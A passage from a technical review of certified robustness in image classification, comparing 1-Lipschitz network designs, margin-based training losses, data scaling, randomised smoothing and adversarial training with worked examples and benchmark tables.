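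A residual layer with ReLU can compute MaxMin. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the convex potential type, x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b). Let W be the single row (−1/√2, 1/√2), with τ = 2 and b = 0. For the input (4, 1), Wx is negative, so ReLU gives zero and the layer leaves the input unchanged. For (1, 4), the layer subtracts (−3, 3) and outputs (4, 1). In both cases, the layer uses one ReLU neuron to put the larger entry first, as MaxMin does, and preserves the input's Euclidean norm.

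Murari and colleagues use this step to represent exactly every 1-Lipschitz function with one output and finitely many linear pieces, because any such function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. These residual networks can therefore approximate every one-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance on a closed and bounded set.

This theorem is of limited use for certification because it does not bound the norm of the first layer, which maps the input to a vector with more entries. Each network it considers is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds may be far above 1. In practice, researchers limit the first layer's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues say that their theory does not show that those networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the theorem as evidence that the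 residual term in layers such as CPL and SLL is enough for such approximation.

A second theorem by Murari and colleagues fixes this by inserting constrained linear maps between the residual layers. Every such network is 1-Lipschitz, and a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs, though the depth can still grow without limit. The proof uses the residual layers only to compute MaxMin steps like the one above, so the result is stronger evidence for sorting than for residual ReLU layers in general.

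Another option is to learn the activation itself. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2024) trains piecewise-linear activations with slopes between −1 and 1. Such an activation can become the absolute value, which is hard to approximate with Lipschitz-constrained ReLU networks. It can also replace MaxMin under a spectral-norm constraint, because max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. Murari and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Neumayer and colleagues that networks with such activations are as expressive as GroupSort networks.

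### What remains unproved for several outputs

All these Euclidean results are for networks with a single output, but a classifier usually has one logit per class. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, as far as they knew, the case of several outputs was still open. Anil and colleagues had already settled it for ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ∞ change in the logits is the largest change in any single logit, so stacking separate 1-Lipschitz networks, one for each logit, gives a 1-Lipschitz network.

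Stacking 1-Lipschitz scores into one vector can raise the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. Ten copies of the same score have a joint constant of up to √10, or about 3.2. Murari and colleagues show that their residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz.

This gap has a limited effect on certification. If an ideal 1-Lipschitz classifier exists, each of its logits is a 1-Lipschitz function with one output, so separate networks can approximate the logits and keep nearly the same margins. For a margin M, bounding the logits separately gives a radius of M/2 instead of M/√2, so the missing theorem would enlarge the guaranteed radius by at most about 41%. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the radius is not reduced.

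### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

Requiring a network to be 1-Lipschitz need not change any of its predictions, because dividing all the logits by the network's Lipschitz constant keeps their order. The requirement can conflict with accuracy only when the certificates must also reach a useful radius r. For example, if two images from different classes are less than 2r apart, the balls of radius r around them overlap, and no classifier can be correct throughout both.

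Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that a Lipschitz function can classify a fixed set of labelled examples perfectly if the classes are separated. If there are two classes and every pair of examples with different labels is more than c apart, a function with Lipschitz constant at most 2/c can classify every example correctly and certify a radius of c/2 around each. The function is 1 at each positive example and −1 at each negative example. Its value moves towards zero at a rate of 2/c with distance from the nearest example, and it is zero wherever the nearest example is at least c/2 away.

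Huster and colleagues found that 95% of the images in CIFAR-10 are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. A suitable function could therefore certify those images at radius 2.29, about sixteen times the common test radius of 36/255. For MNIST, the corresponding distance and radius are 4.06 and 2.03.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*. They measured the separation between classes in standard image datasets and found it larger than the perturbations that researchers usually test. This means there are accurate classifiers that change slowly around the data. One such classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest example of each class and picks the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least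 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so its own class stays nearest.

These constructions prove only that a function exists for the given examples. Huster and colleagues expect their construction to generalise poorly, and it gives a score of zero to any new image that is more than c/2 from every example. Wide separation between known images does not show that a network can learn the right boundary from them.

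*Pay attention to your loss*, by Béthune and colleagues, argues that a 1-Lipschitz classifier can fit any separable data and that the choice of loss sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. For example, suppose that a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes can give two training images margins of either 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.4 and −0.1. Only the first choice classifies both correctly. The usual cross-entropy loss of an image with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the totals are 1.289 and 1.257, and minimizing the loss selects the choice with an error. Multiplying the logits by 100 inside the loss leaves the set of available functions unchanged, but the totals become about 0.0001 and 10, so minimizing the loss selects the choice that classifies both images correctly. Brau and colleagues describe the same trade-off: raising the loss's temperature, which divides the logits, improves certified accuracy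 at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

The networks' limited expressive power did hurt results in early experiments. When Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound of a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on the test images, and adding layers helped little. This suggests that the networks could not fit the training data with large margins, rather than that they overfitted.

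On MNIST, better layers removed the loss in ordinary accuracy. In tests by Anil and colleagues, a fully connected ReLU network without constraints had a test error of 1.61%, while a MaxMin network with orthogonal weights and a fixed Lipschitz bound had 1.25%. They chose the bound from values between 0.1 and 100, so we can infer little about certified radii from this comparison. On CIFAR-10 a gap remains. Their unconstrained wide residual network reached 95.3% accuracy, while Hu and colleagues report 85.0% for LipNeXt. The two networks differ in design and training, so this ten-point gap does not measure the effect of the constraint alone. The existence proofs show only that the separation of the known images does not force such a gap.

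### Harder limits in ℓ∞ distance

For ℓ∞ certificates, standard layers lose much more, and depth does not help. Huster and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks by following the output's slope along a straight line through the input space. They add up all the changes in slope along the line and the absolute slopes at its two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1, for a total of 4.

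A linear layer can multiply this total by at most its ∞-norm, and ReLU cannot increase it. The total starts at no more than 2, so a network whose ∞-norms have product k has a total of at most 2k. The absolute value therefore needs k to be at least 2, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag with nine corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 20, so it needs k to be at least 10. The radius certified using k is then at most a tenth of what the true Lipschitz constant would allow.

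Huster and colleagues extend this limit to spectral norms, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ∞-norm. The column (1, 1) is a counterexample, since its spectral norm is √2 and its ∞-norm is 1. The 100-layer network described earlier also exceeds the supposed limit, because its total is at least 3.9 while the product of its spectral norms is 1.

Zhang and colleagues proved a broader limit, which covers every 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each neuron separately, including learned ones. Their examples are Boolean functions, which map d bits to one bit. Any two different input vectors are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz function can certify a radius of 1/2 around each. But for every nonconstant Boolean function that depends only on how many input bits are 1, there is a dataset on which no standard network with ∞-norms of at most 1 can certify a radius above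 1/(2d). With 100 bits, the limit is 0.005 instead of 0.5.

The OR function, which returns 1 if any input is 1, shows where this number comes from. When all d inputs are 0, switching on any one of them changes a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by that input's weight. The absolute values of these weights add up to at most 1, so the sizes of the d possible changes do too, and the activation cannot enlarge any of them. The absolute weights of each neuron in later layers also add up to at most 1, so the total stays at most 1 in every layer.

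The changes in the gap between the two logits therefore add up to at most 2, so at least one switch changes the gap by at most 2/d. That switch must turn a lead for "0" into a lead for "1", so one of the two leads is at most 1/d. The certified radius in ℓ∞ distance is half the lead, so for that input it is at most 1/(2d).

The limit applies to the certificate, not to the network's actual robustness. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the largest of d inputs exactly and compare it with 1/2, and its decision stays the same under any input change smaller than 1/2. Scaling down the network's weights to satisfy the constraint doesn't change its decisions, but it makes the margins too small to certify them.

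The same reasoning limits how well standard networks can approximate functions. Zhang and colleagues show that any standard network approximating the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so when d is large, even the best standard network barely improves on a constant's worst-case error.

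Sorting avoids this limit, because MaxMin computes a maximum directly. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that some Boolean functions of d inputs need a MaxMin network whose depth grows in proportion to d. A more compact alternative is the ℓ∞-distance neuron, which outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector, plus a bias. It is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. If the learned vector and the bias are zero and the inputs are non-negative, a single neuron outputs the largest input. Two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function.

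Zhang and colleagues combine both ideas in SortNet, whose neurons sort values from largest to smallest and then take a weighted sum. In the practical version, each weight is ρ times the previous one. For example, when ρ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the weighted sum of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.6. When ρ is zero, only the largest value counts, and the neuron becomes an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

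Training can avoid the sorting by keeping each value with probability 1 − ρ and taking the largest one kept, because the average result is exactly this weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues report that SortNet certified more than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets. On a variant of ImageNet, it beat the best previous result and trained 22 times faster.

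## How are Lipschitz networks trained to have large margins?

A network with a known Lipschitz bound certifies little unless its margins are large relative to that bound, so the training loss has to enlarge them. Rearranging the formula for the certified radius gives the size they need:

certified robust accuracy at radius ε = share of test images with M > √2 · L · ε,

where M is the correct class's margin. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the correct class must lead by more than 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.1 therefore doesn't count, and one with a margin of 0.7 does. Raising the 0.1 to 0.21 would add an image to the certified share, while raising the 0.7 to 0.9 would change nothing.

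Gradient descent can't maximise this share directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually has no effect on it, so researchers minimise smoother losses instead. These losses differ mainly in how much they still reward extra margin on an image that already meets the target.

### What ordinary cross-entropy does

With a single rival class, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᴹ). An unconstrained network can lower this loss by scaling up its logits. For an image with a margin of 0.1, multiplying the logits by 100 cuts the loss from 0.64 to 0.00005. The margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow by a factor of 100, so the certified radius doesn't change.

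A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so its loss falls only if the margins grow. But the loss contains no target radius. Its slope, the rate at which it falls as the margin grows, is 0.48 at a margin of 0.1 and still 0.33 at 0.7. Training therefore enlarges margins that are already large enough almost as strongly as those that are too small. The network can't give every image a large margin, so many images end up with small ones.

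Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, trace this complaint about cross-entropy to a 2022 paper by Singla and colleagues. That paper's remedy, certificate regularisation, subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from the loss. This steepens the loss's slope by γ for every correctly classified image, whether its margin is 0.1 or 0.7, and leaves the slope unchanged for misclassified images.

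### Losses with a target margin

The table compares the main losses for a 1-Lipschitz network with one rival class. The required margin r is 0.20, and the temperatures t and T are both 1/4. The exponent β = 2 in the last row is only an example.

| Loss | Formula | Slope at M = 0.1 | Slope at M = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + exp(−M)) | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Hinge | max(0, r − M) | 1 | 0 |
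| Lipschitz-margin training | log(1 + exp(r − M)) | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Offset and temperature | t · log(1 + exp((r − M)/t)) | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| GloRo | log(1 + exp(−M) + exp(r − M)) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Logit annealing | −T(1 − p)^β · log p, with p = 1/(1 + exp((r − M)/T)) | 0.48 | 0.005 |

**Hinge loss.** The hinge loss follows the identity most closely. It is zero once an image's margin meets the target and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. It does not encourage margins beyond the target, although margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images. A common remedy is to train for a larger radius than the one used in the test. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, which raises the required margin from 0.20 to 0.30 for a test at 36/255.

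In **Lipschitz-margin training**, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · L · c to every logit except the correct one, where c is the radius they want, and then apply the usual loss. In the table, this hardly changes the balance between the two images. But the method was meant for networks whose Lipschitz constant can change. In these, multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies L, and therefore the added amount, by 100. Scaling up the logits therefore no longer lowers the loss of an image with a small radius. The loss of the image with margin 0.7 falls almost to zero, but the loss of the image with margin 0.1 rises from 0.74 to 10.

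If c is extremely large, the best network under this loss is a constant function, because its Lipschitz constant is zero and the loss adds nothing to the wrong logits. To keep training stable, Tsuzuku and colleagues raise c gradually over the first five passes through the data. They also limit the added amount to the image's current margin. For an image with a margin of 0.1, they add 0.1 instead of 0.20, and for a misclassified image they add nothing.

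**Offset and temperature.** Prach and Lampert subtract an offset u from the correct logit, divide all the logits by a temperature t, apply cross-entropy, and multiply the result by t. Subtracting u from the correct logit has the same effect as adding it to all the others, so with t = 1 and L = 1 this is Lipschitz-margin training. A smaller t brings the loss closer to the hinge loss.

Lowering the temperature in the loss has the same effect for a 1-Lipschitz network as a larger Lipschitz constant has for an unconstrained one. *LiST* (2026), a study of how well networks' probabilities match their accuracy, points out that dividing the logits of an L-Lipschitz network by a temperature T makes the network L/T-Lipschitz. With T = 1/4, the loss is therefore computed on the logits of a 4-Lipschitz network, even though the original network is 1-Lipschitz.

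**GloRo.** Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo in 2021. It adds one output to the network, an "uncertain" class with the logit

F_⊥ = max F_j + √2 · L · ε,

where the maximum runs over every class except the predicted one. If the two ordinary logits are 0.1 and 0, the extra logit is 0.20 and wins, so the network abstains. If they are 0.7 and 0, the predicted class wins and the network certifies it. Training applies cross-entropy to all the outputs, with the true class as the label. The network learns to avoid abstaining as part of learning to classify. Like Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo computes L from the layers and includes it in the loss. The false certificates described earlier came from its program, not from this construction.

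**EMMA.** With many classes, one can choose a separate offset m_j for each rival j:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(F_j + m_j − F_y)), summed over the rivals.

Lipschitz-margin training uses the same offset for every competing class. EMMA, from a 2023 paper by Hu, Zou and colleagues, varies the offset with the competing class. Brau and colleagues explain that EMMA therefore requires the large radius against the class that is close, rather than equally against all classes. With one competing class and an offset of 0.20, the slopes are again 0.52 and 0.38.

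The difference appears with more than two classes. Suppose the correct class leads one rival by 0.1 and another by 0.7. With equal offsets of 0.20, the slopes for the two leads are 0.41 and 0.22. If only the closer rival has the offset, the slopes are 0.42 and 0.19.

### Reducing the reward for large margins

The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues keeps an offset and a temperature but also has a factor of (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after both adjustments. As the margin grows, p approaches 1 and this factor approaches zero. In the table, the loss's slope at a margin of 0.1 is about 100 times its slope at 0.7. Without the factor, the ratio is five.

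Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity, so training should shift margin from images that don't need it to others. To support this, they prove that the average margin loss on the training set is at least the network's error rate minus twice its Rademacher complexity and minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. They bound it by L/τ times the average length of an image, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero.

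This bound is far too large to prove their point for real images. If a CIFAR-10 image's pixel values average 0.5, its length is at least 27. With L = 1 and τ = 0.2, the bound on the complexity is then above 130. Since the error rate is at most 1, the theorem guarantees only that the loss exceeds some negative number.

The experiments give better support, though the gains are modest. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the certified radii were:

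| Loss | Median radius | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 |

Certificate regularisation raised the median radius but also spread the radii out, as expected from a loss that keeps rewarding images with large margins. Logit annealing raised the median further, with less spread.

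On ImageNet, changing only the loss of LiResNet raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, and ordinary accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8%. On CIFAR-10, the larger BRONet gained 0.4 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 but lost 0.5 points at 108/255.

### Choosing between accuracy and radius

The offset and temperature can matter much more than the choice of loss. Prach and Lampert trained their smallest network on CIFAR-10 with five settings of the offset u and temperature t, changing both in proportion. The first column gives the offset's target radius, u/√2, and the last five columns give accuracy in per cent.

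| Target radius | t | Ordinary | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

At every test radius, the best setting uses a target radius 1.8 to 4 times as large. Past some point, raising the target lowers every score. Because u and t change together, the table doesn't separate their effects.

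Moving the target from 1/4 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 7 points and raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by 15 points, while certified accuracy at 36/255 barely changes. Differences between two architectures trained with different offsets are therefore partly due to the offsets. Prach and Lampert attribute their network's low ordinary accuracy to having trained it for high robustness.

The trade-off also appears in other networks. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers, a target of c = 0.01 gave 96.4% accuracy and a median certified radius above 0.029. With c = 0.1 and a small change to the architecture, the median radius rose above 0.08 and accuracy fell to 86%. The billion-parameter LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues reached 55.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet when trained for radius 36/255 and 40.2% when trained for radius 1.

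### Generated images and the amount of data

More training images help far more than a new loss does. Lai and colleagues added images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. For BRONet with logit annealing, the gains in percentage points were:

| Data | Images added | Ordinary accuracy | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 5.6 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
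| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 7.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The smaller gain on ImageNet is unsurprising because its training set, which has more than a million photographs, grew less than threefold. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so the generated images made its training set about 80 times as large.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2025), Prach and Lampert measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the training set. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that it grows logarithmically, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5%.

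This rule doesn't extend to the generated images. Going from 50,000 to about 4 million images is a little over six doublings, which at five points each would add 32 points and raise BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to above 100%. The actual gain was 7.7 points, or about 1.2 per doubling. One likely reason is that a generator trained on the same photographs adds less new information than new photographs would.

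Uncertified defences need even more data. According to Brau and colleagues, the best robust accuracy against known attacks on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The researchers who trained it estimate that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that closing most of the gap would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new images falls while ordinary accuracy holds steady or improves. Hu and colleagues met it when they enlarged LipNeXt without generated data, and blame the small size of the CIFAR training sets. Their CIFAR-10 results already show signs of it, though only at the larger radii:

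| Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

With generated images, a larger network did better at every radius, which supports their explanation. But a smaller offset also raises ordinary accuracy and lowers certified accuracy at large radii. Comparing margins on the training images would help separate the two causes. If a larger network has wider margins on those images but narrower ones on new images, it is overfitting.

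## How much accuracy can be certified on images?

At a radius of 36/255, the best Lipschitz network certifies 73% of CIFAR-10 test images when trained on the original photographs alone, and 82% when generated images are added. On ImageNet it certifies 41% at the same radius, and the best ImageNet score at radius 1 is 22%. Randomised smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at radius 1, but it needs thousands of runs per image and each certificate has a small chance of being false.

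### What the radii allow

On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36, or 36² = 1,296 values to change by 1 each. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1% of those in a 224-by-224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet. A distance of 1 allows 65,025 values to change by 1 each, or 43% of the values in the 224-by-224 image.

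Some changes that nobody would notice fall outside these radii. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one step (1/255) is a change of length 0.22, which is more than 36/255 (0.14). Brightening the 224-by-224 photograph by one step is a change of length 1.52. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.73.

### The best Lipschitz networks

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks. The table shows results without generated images, with the oldest network for each dataset as history.

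| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 43.3% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
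| ImageNet | LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The tutorial by Brau and colleagues, from October 2026, discusses no image classifier newer than LipNeXt.

For radius 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network, which reached 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy. The 57.0% ordinary accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 therefore come from different networks. LiResNet reached 18.8% ordinary and 14.2% certified accuracy.

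Newer networks are not better at every radius. At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the large AOL network from 2022 certifies 49.0% of images, while the LipNeXt in the table certifies 43.3%. AOL's ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%, which fits the trade-off that Prach and Lampert found when they varied the offset in its loss.

### What drove the gains

Larger networks had higher certified accuracy, and adding width helped more than adding depth. Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at radius 1. With 32 blocks, raising the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels increased certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, raising the depth from 8 to 128 blocks increased it from 22.4% to 26.8%, but going from 64 to 128 brought no gain. Each change multiplied the number of parameters by 16, from about 64 million to about a billion. Among the networks with a billion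 parameters, the one with 32 blocks worked best.

These gains required many more parameters. Each doubling of the parameters by widening the network added less than two points of certified accuracy. On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.

A much smaller network can certify about as much if it also trains on generated images. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certifies 40.7% of ImageNet at radius 36/255 when trained this way. Without generated images, LipNeXt certifies 40.3% with one billion parameters and 41.2% with two billion. Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt leads earlier work by 3 points at this radius, but the larger version leads this BRONet by only half a point. They report no ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated images, so it is unclear how far the gains from size and from generated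 images would add up.

The type of layer matters less. Lai and colleagues, quoted by Hu and colleagues, compared seven ways to control the Lipschitz constant, using generated images and networks with 59 to 83 million parameters. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers reached 77.7%, 16 points more than in the 2021 network. Generated images added 7.7 points to BRONet, so if they helped the Cayley network about as much, roughly half of its improvement came from other changes, such as its larger size and newer loss.

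LipNeXt's design improves certified accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and more on harder data. With 64 million parameters, it certifies 0.6 points more than BRONet on CIFAR-10, 1.1 more on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 more on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing this activation with MaxMin lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a point.

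### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz argument

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leading methods against Euclidean perturbations. Smoothing takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to give for the noisy input.

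The class probabilities change smoothly with the input, even if the base classifier is extremely sensitive. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier answers "cat" at x + σz, where the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such number is below t. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ.

Along any direction u of length 1, the slope of p is 1/σ times the average of z·u, with z·u counted as zero wherever the base classifier's answer is not "cat". For a given p, this average is largest when the base classifier answers "cat" exactly where z·u is highest. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) along u, which is the product of the two slopes, is at most 1/σ.

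Two transformed scores can approach each other at a rate of at most 2/σ. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes, dividing the gap between their transformed scores by this rate gives

certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019, and Brau and colleagues present it as a Lipschitz certificate. It equals M/(2L) with L = 1/σ. The larger radius with √2 would not be valid here because, with two classes, the transformed scores are always negatives of each other, so both can change at the maximum rate L in opposite directions.

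Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so a program classifies many noisy copies of the image, often 10,000, and calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen probability, often 99.9%. It then replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, certifying radius 1 requires a lower bound of 97.7% on p_A. With σ = 1, 84.1% is enough, but the base classifier must classify images with twice as much noise.

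The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is about 99.93% and the radius is 3.2σ, so with σ = 0.25 it cannot exceed 0.8. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested one smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels. With σ = 0.25, the classifier had 86.6% ordinary accuracy and certified 35.3% of the images at radius 0.75, but none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3% at radius 1, but ordinary accuracy fell to 48.0%.

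Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each image. The certificate holds as long as σ is constant within the certified distance, so they use a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Certification takes about 60% longer. On ImageNet, their method certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 52.4% at radius 1 and none at radius 2.

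### Accuracy, cost and probability of error

The strongest smoothed classifiers use a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each noisy image in one step, then pass the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that the diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. They train the classifier further on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible.

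The table compares results on ImageNet at radius 1. The figures for Carlini and colleagues' method come from Sun and colleagues and use σ = 0.5.

| | LipNeXt | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 552 million (denoiser) + 305 million (classifier) | 552 million (denoiser) + 87 million (classifier) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 41.0% | 74.4% | 79% |
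| Certified at radius 1 | 22.4% | 52.4% | 64% |
| Runs per certificate | 1 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that a certificate is false | none in exact arithmetic | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% has a standard error of about 5 points. They list 59% for a fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method, and the difference could be due to chance. Both smoothing methods beat LipNeXt by far too much for chance to explain.

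Smoothing also leads at smaller radii. Carlini and colleagues' method certifies 64.4% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at radius 0.14. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues list 63.4% at radius 0.5 for SmoothAdv, a smoothing method from 2019. LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% at radius 108/255 (0.42), even with generated images. Smoothing puts no constraint on the base classifier's weights, so it can use the most accurate pretrained networks.

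This accuracy takes far more computation. Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing on one RTX 4090 graphics processor. At that speed, certifying the 10,000 test images would take 39 hours. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies, but by their count it still takes 100 runs.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that reducing it requires many more noisy copies of the image. But if every noisy copy gets the same answer, doubling the number of copies is enough to lower the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% without reducing the radius. LipNeXt's certificate has no sampling error, but rounding errors and bugs can still make it false.

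### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack but gives no certificate. At each step, the training algorithm searches for a small perturbation of each training image that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because the search can miss the worst perturbation, training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues explain.

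Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against known attacks, a result of adversarial training. They do not state the distance or radius, but the usual test for such training lets every colour value change by up to 8/255. A change of that size can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. The best certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 has already fallen to 68.6% at 72/255.

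Part of the gap between these numbers comes from how robustness was measured, because attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy (74%) and certificates give a lower bound (68.6%).

### Labelling every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues built a 1-Lipschitz network for this task and certified how many pixels an attacker can change at once (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025).

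Each pixel has its own margin, and the usual formula turns it into a radius R for that pixel. The Lipschitz bound applies to the logits of all the pixels together, so an attacker has to divide a limited total change among them. To change a set of pixels, a perturbation of length ε must satisfy

Σ R² ≤ ε², summed over the changed pixels.

In the worst case, a perturbation changes the pixels with the smallest radii, so a program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the sum exceeds ε². Suppose every pixel in a 1,024-by-1,024 image has a radius of 0.001. A perturbation of length 0.1 could change any one of them, but at most 10,000 together, which is about 1% of the image. Pixels that the network already gets wrong have radius zero, so they count as errors from the start.

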